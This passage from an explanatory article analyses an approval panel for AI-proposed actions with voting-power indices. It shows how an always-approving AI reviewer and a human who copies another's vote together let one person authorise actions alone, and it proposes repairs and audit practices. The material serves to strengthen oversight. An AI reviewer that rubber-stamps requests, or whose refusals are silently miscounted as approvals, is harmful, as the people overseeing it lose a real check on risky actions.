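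If O always follows E, five winning coalitions remain. When E approves, O does too, and R's approval makes three, so E can authorise any action alone. S and L can also authorise an action together when E refuses, but they cannot block anything E approves. The E–O bloc is pivotal in 3 of the 4 ways S and L can vote. S and L are each pivotal in 1 of 4 cases, when E refuses and the other of the two approves.

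E can act alone only because both habits are present. If only R's vote were automatic, E would still need another human. If O followed E but R judged each request properly, E would still need a yes from R, S or L. An auditor who checked the two habits separately could easily miss that together they let E act alone.

The safety officer pays for the bloc. S's Banzhaf measure falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while L's stays at 0.25.

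O may also follow E only some of the time. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the Banzhaf measure to correlated votes within a team. On this panel, if O copies E on half the requests and decides independently on the rest, E's measure is 0.63 and S's is 0.38. E can still authorise a request alone whenever O copies its vote.

### Comparing the repairs

The table compares three changes to the rule, all of which remove R's vote. The last also removes O's. Where O still has a vote, O follows E, and E's values include O's vote.

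| | No repair | Three of the four humans | S and two other humans | Two of E, S and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can authorise | E alone; S with L | E with S or L | E with S | any two |
| Who can block | E with S or L | E alone; S with L | E alone; S alone | any two |
| Banzhaf measure of E, S, L | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Preventive power of E, S, L | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
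| Routine requests refused | 0.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 97% | 85% | 75% | 95% |

The last two rows use Anthropic's reported Claude Code approval rates of 97 percent for permission prompts and 86 percent for dangerous commands. Both rows assume that E, S and L decide independently, so they are useful for comparing the rules but do not predict what this panel would do.

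If three of the four humans must approve, E needs S or L to pass an action. The charter can drop its condition about E or S, since any three humans include at least one of them. The drawback is that E gains a veto, because S and L have only two votes between them. This does little harm when refusing is the safe choice, but E could also block an urgent correction to the database. S can stop an action that E wants only if L also refuses.

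This repair changes preventive power but not the Banzhaf measure. S used to be pivotal when E refused and L approved, and is now pivotal when E approves and L refuses, which is equally likely in a random vote.

Requiring approval from S and two other humans lets S, the safety officer, stop any request, and it blocks the most dangerous ones. But E and O always vote together, so L becomes a null player. The repair would work much better if O voted independently, which would raise L's Banzhaf measure to 0.25. The rule also stops all approvals when S is away, unless S has a deputy. A company that needs the lawyer's review to count should name L in the rule or replace O.

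If approval requires any two of E, S and L, nobody can authorise or block an action alone, and L has as much power as E or S. O has no vote but can still comment on requests. This rule barely delays routine work, but it lets through nearly as many dangerous requests as the current rule because any two lenient approvers are enough to authorise one.

Adding AI reviewers would probably achieve little. If the company added two more like R and raised the quota to 5-of-7, all three would approve and E and O would supply the other two votes, so E could still authorise alone. Even AI reviewers that sometimes refuse tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that one small AI judge scored 46.3 percent on a difficult benchmark with a single answer and 48.2 percent with a majority vote over five. *Beyond Consensus* reports that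 letting a minority of AI judges reject a request works better than a majority vote, but this is still limited by how poorly the judges spot bad work.

The company can also try to change O's habit by hiding votes until everyone has answered. At the FDA, fewer of the drugs recommended under simultaneous voting later left the market or received the strongest safety warning, but this compares two periods, so other changes may have contributed. Hidden votes may not be enough if O still knows what E wants. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required double checks, but only about 1 percent were fully independent. The review recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before seeing the first nurse's work. O could likewise examine the proposed database change before hearing E's opinion.

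Requiring approval from three of the four humans and hiding their votes is probably the best first repair for this panel. If O still follows E, E at least cannot act alone. If O starts deciding independently, any two humans can block an action, nobody has a veto, and each has a preventive power of 0.6.

### What goes into the audit report

The report should start with the rule as modelled, including every assumption about how people vote, so that the panel's members can correct it. It should then list the smallest groups that can authorise or block an action, which readers can understand without knowing what a power index is.

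Researchers publish similar counts for organisations whose members vote with digital tokens and can delegate their votes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that one delegate controlled half of the delegated votes in an organisation called ENS, while it took 13 delegates to exceed half in Compound and 16 in Uniswap.

Such a count should treat a bloc as one member. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a standard for assessing networks built on the Ethereum blockchain, does this for security councils, which are panels that approve changes to a network's software. Signatures that belong to one entity count as one, and the threshold becomes the smallest number of entities that can supply the required signatures. If E and O count as one entity, the invented panel's threshold falls from three to two, and since R is certain to vote yes, only one real decision remains.

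The main results for the panel fit into one table.

| | Written rule | R always approves | O also follows E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest groups that can authorise | any three including E or S | any two humans including E or S | E; S with L |
| Smallest groups that can block | E with S; otherwise any three | E with S; otherwise any three humans | E with S or L |
| Banzhaf measure of E, S, L, O | 0.44, 0.44, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 (E with O), 0.25, 0.25 |
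| Preventive power of E, S, L, O | 0.47, 0.47, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 (E with O), 0.2, 0.2 |

The auditor should then repeat the calculation for several propensities. The next table shows the results for the panel as it works now. The propensity of 0.61 is the rate at which Claude Code's users accept plans, and 0.97 is again the rate at which they approve permission prompts.

| Propensity | Actions approved | Probability that E–O is pivotal | Probability that S is pivotal | Probability that L is pivotal |
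|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.61 | 76% | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.97 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At a propensity of 0.97, E is pivotal for only 6 percent of requests, because S and L nearly always approve and their two votes together are enough without E's. But E can authorise every request alone, so a report that gave only the pivotal probability would make E seem to pose almost no risk.

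Suspected blocs need their own entry, with the evidence on both sides.

| Suspected bloc | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or still missing | Effect if it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| O follows E | O refused the same 20 requests as E, usually votes second and reports to E | Nobody has tested O with E's vote hidden | With R's yes, E can authorise alone |
| R sides with the proposing system | R approved all 200 requests | R has not yet faced requests that it ought to refuse | Two humans are enough |
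| S and L vote together | Both refused 4 of the 20 requests that E refused | Independent decisions at their refusal rates would give 3.6 | S and L could authorise anything either of them wanted |

The third suspicion has almost no support, but listing it shows that the auditor checked. The report should also explain how a bloc arose. *Annexations and alliances* distinguishes blocs that one party imposes from those that members form voluntarily. If O copies E, E has all of the bloc's power. If they agree on a position first, O may have some of it. For blocs of three or more, *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* explains that the sum of the members' measures may be too high or too low, partly because members lose the chance to vote against each other.

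Finally, the report should list who appoints the approvers and who can change the rule. *Security Councils in Practice* (L2BEAT, 2026), a review of five security councils, notes that the team behind the Taiko network chose all of its council's members, including some of its own employees. The Scroll network's team abolished its council. L2BEAT argues that such a change should follow a procedure set in advance, with a longer delay than ordinary decisions.

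### Which findings call for action

There seems to be no accepted limit on one approver's power, whether expressed as a Banzhaf measure, a share of power or a preventive power. L2BEAT's standard comes closest, but it sets rules for the whole panel rather than a maximum for any member. It requires a security council to have at least eight members, 75 percent of whom must agree. Base's *Security Council*, published by a network that meets the standard, gives the further condition that people outside the network's main operator must be able to block a decision. Blocking takes three outsiders on a council of eight with a quota of six.

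The last condition is a good test for any panel with a suspected bloc. Under the current rule, S and L cannot stop E and O. Together they could stop them if the rule required three of the four humans, and S could stop them alone if the rule required S and two others.

Without a numerical limit, the auditor has to compare the findings with what the charter is meant to achieve. E's ability to authorise actions without any other approver needs an immediate response, because the charter requires three approvals. An approver who is meant as a safeguard but is a null player also needs attention, as does a veto that the company never intended to give. E's measure of 0.44 under the written rule, compared with L's 0.31, is no cause for concern because it follows from a condition that the company chose.

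### When the result is wrong

The auditor can find many mistakes by applying the model to every decision in the log. If an action went ahead with approvals only from L, O and R, the software isn't enforcing the condition about E or S. If an action failed even though E, O and R all approved it, someone may have a veto that the charter doesn't mention.

The log can also show that approvers are less independent than the model assumes. Suppose S and L each approve about 90 percent of all requests. If they decided independently of E, both would approve about 16 of the 20 requests that E refused. In the log, both approved only 7. The difference is far too large to be chance, and most likely all three noticed the same problems. *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) compares voters with shared loyalties to common-cause failures in engineering, where one fault disables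 several parts at once. The auditor should run a separate calculation for doubtful requests, because a propensity of 0.9 greatly overstates how often S and L would overrule E.

R's perfect approval record could come from a software fault. When Yang and colleagues had AI judges debate each other, they found that their program had counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for the first option. The program hadn't stored the original answers, so they couldn't tell how often this happened. If the panel's software counts an unreadable answer from R as a yes, R may have refused requests without anyone noticing. The log should therefore keep R's full answers.

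Missing votes can also be hard to interpret. According to L2BEAT, outsiders cannot tell whether a member of the Arbitrum network's security council who didn't vote was opposed or just unavailable. A log that records refusals separately from missing answers at least shows which approvers are hard to reach.

A correct analysis of the panel can still mislead if important actions bypass the panel. Over six days, Scroll's team raised two fee settings through its own approval process, and users paid far too much. The security council was formally responsible for protecting users from such abuse, but nobody had assigned it to monitor these settings or given it the tools to do so. Because the increases didn't go through the council, an auditor who examined only its votes would have found nothing wrong.

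### When to repeat the audit

The company should repeat the audit whenever the panel's membership, a reporting line, the quota or the approval software changes. It should also audit a busy panel every year, even if nothing obvious has changed, because habits like O's can develop gradually.

A new model or new instructions for R are another reason. Yang and colleagues found that moving from the smallest version of the AI judge Qwen3 to the next size raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 46 to 62 percent. Successive releases of another model, MiniMax, made no statistically reliable difference. So the company can't tell from a version number whether R's votes will change. It should give the old and new versions the same past requests, including some that R ought to refuse, and compare the answers one by one.

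The auditor should also measure the propensities again after a repair, because people may adapt to the new rule. When the FDA's committees began voting simultaneously, members asked each other a larger share of the questions and divided the speaking time more equally.
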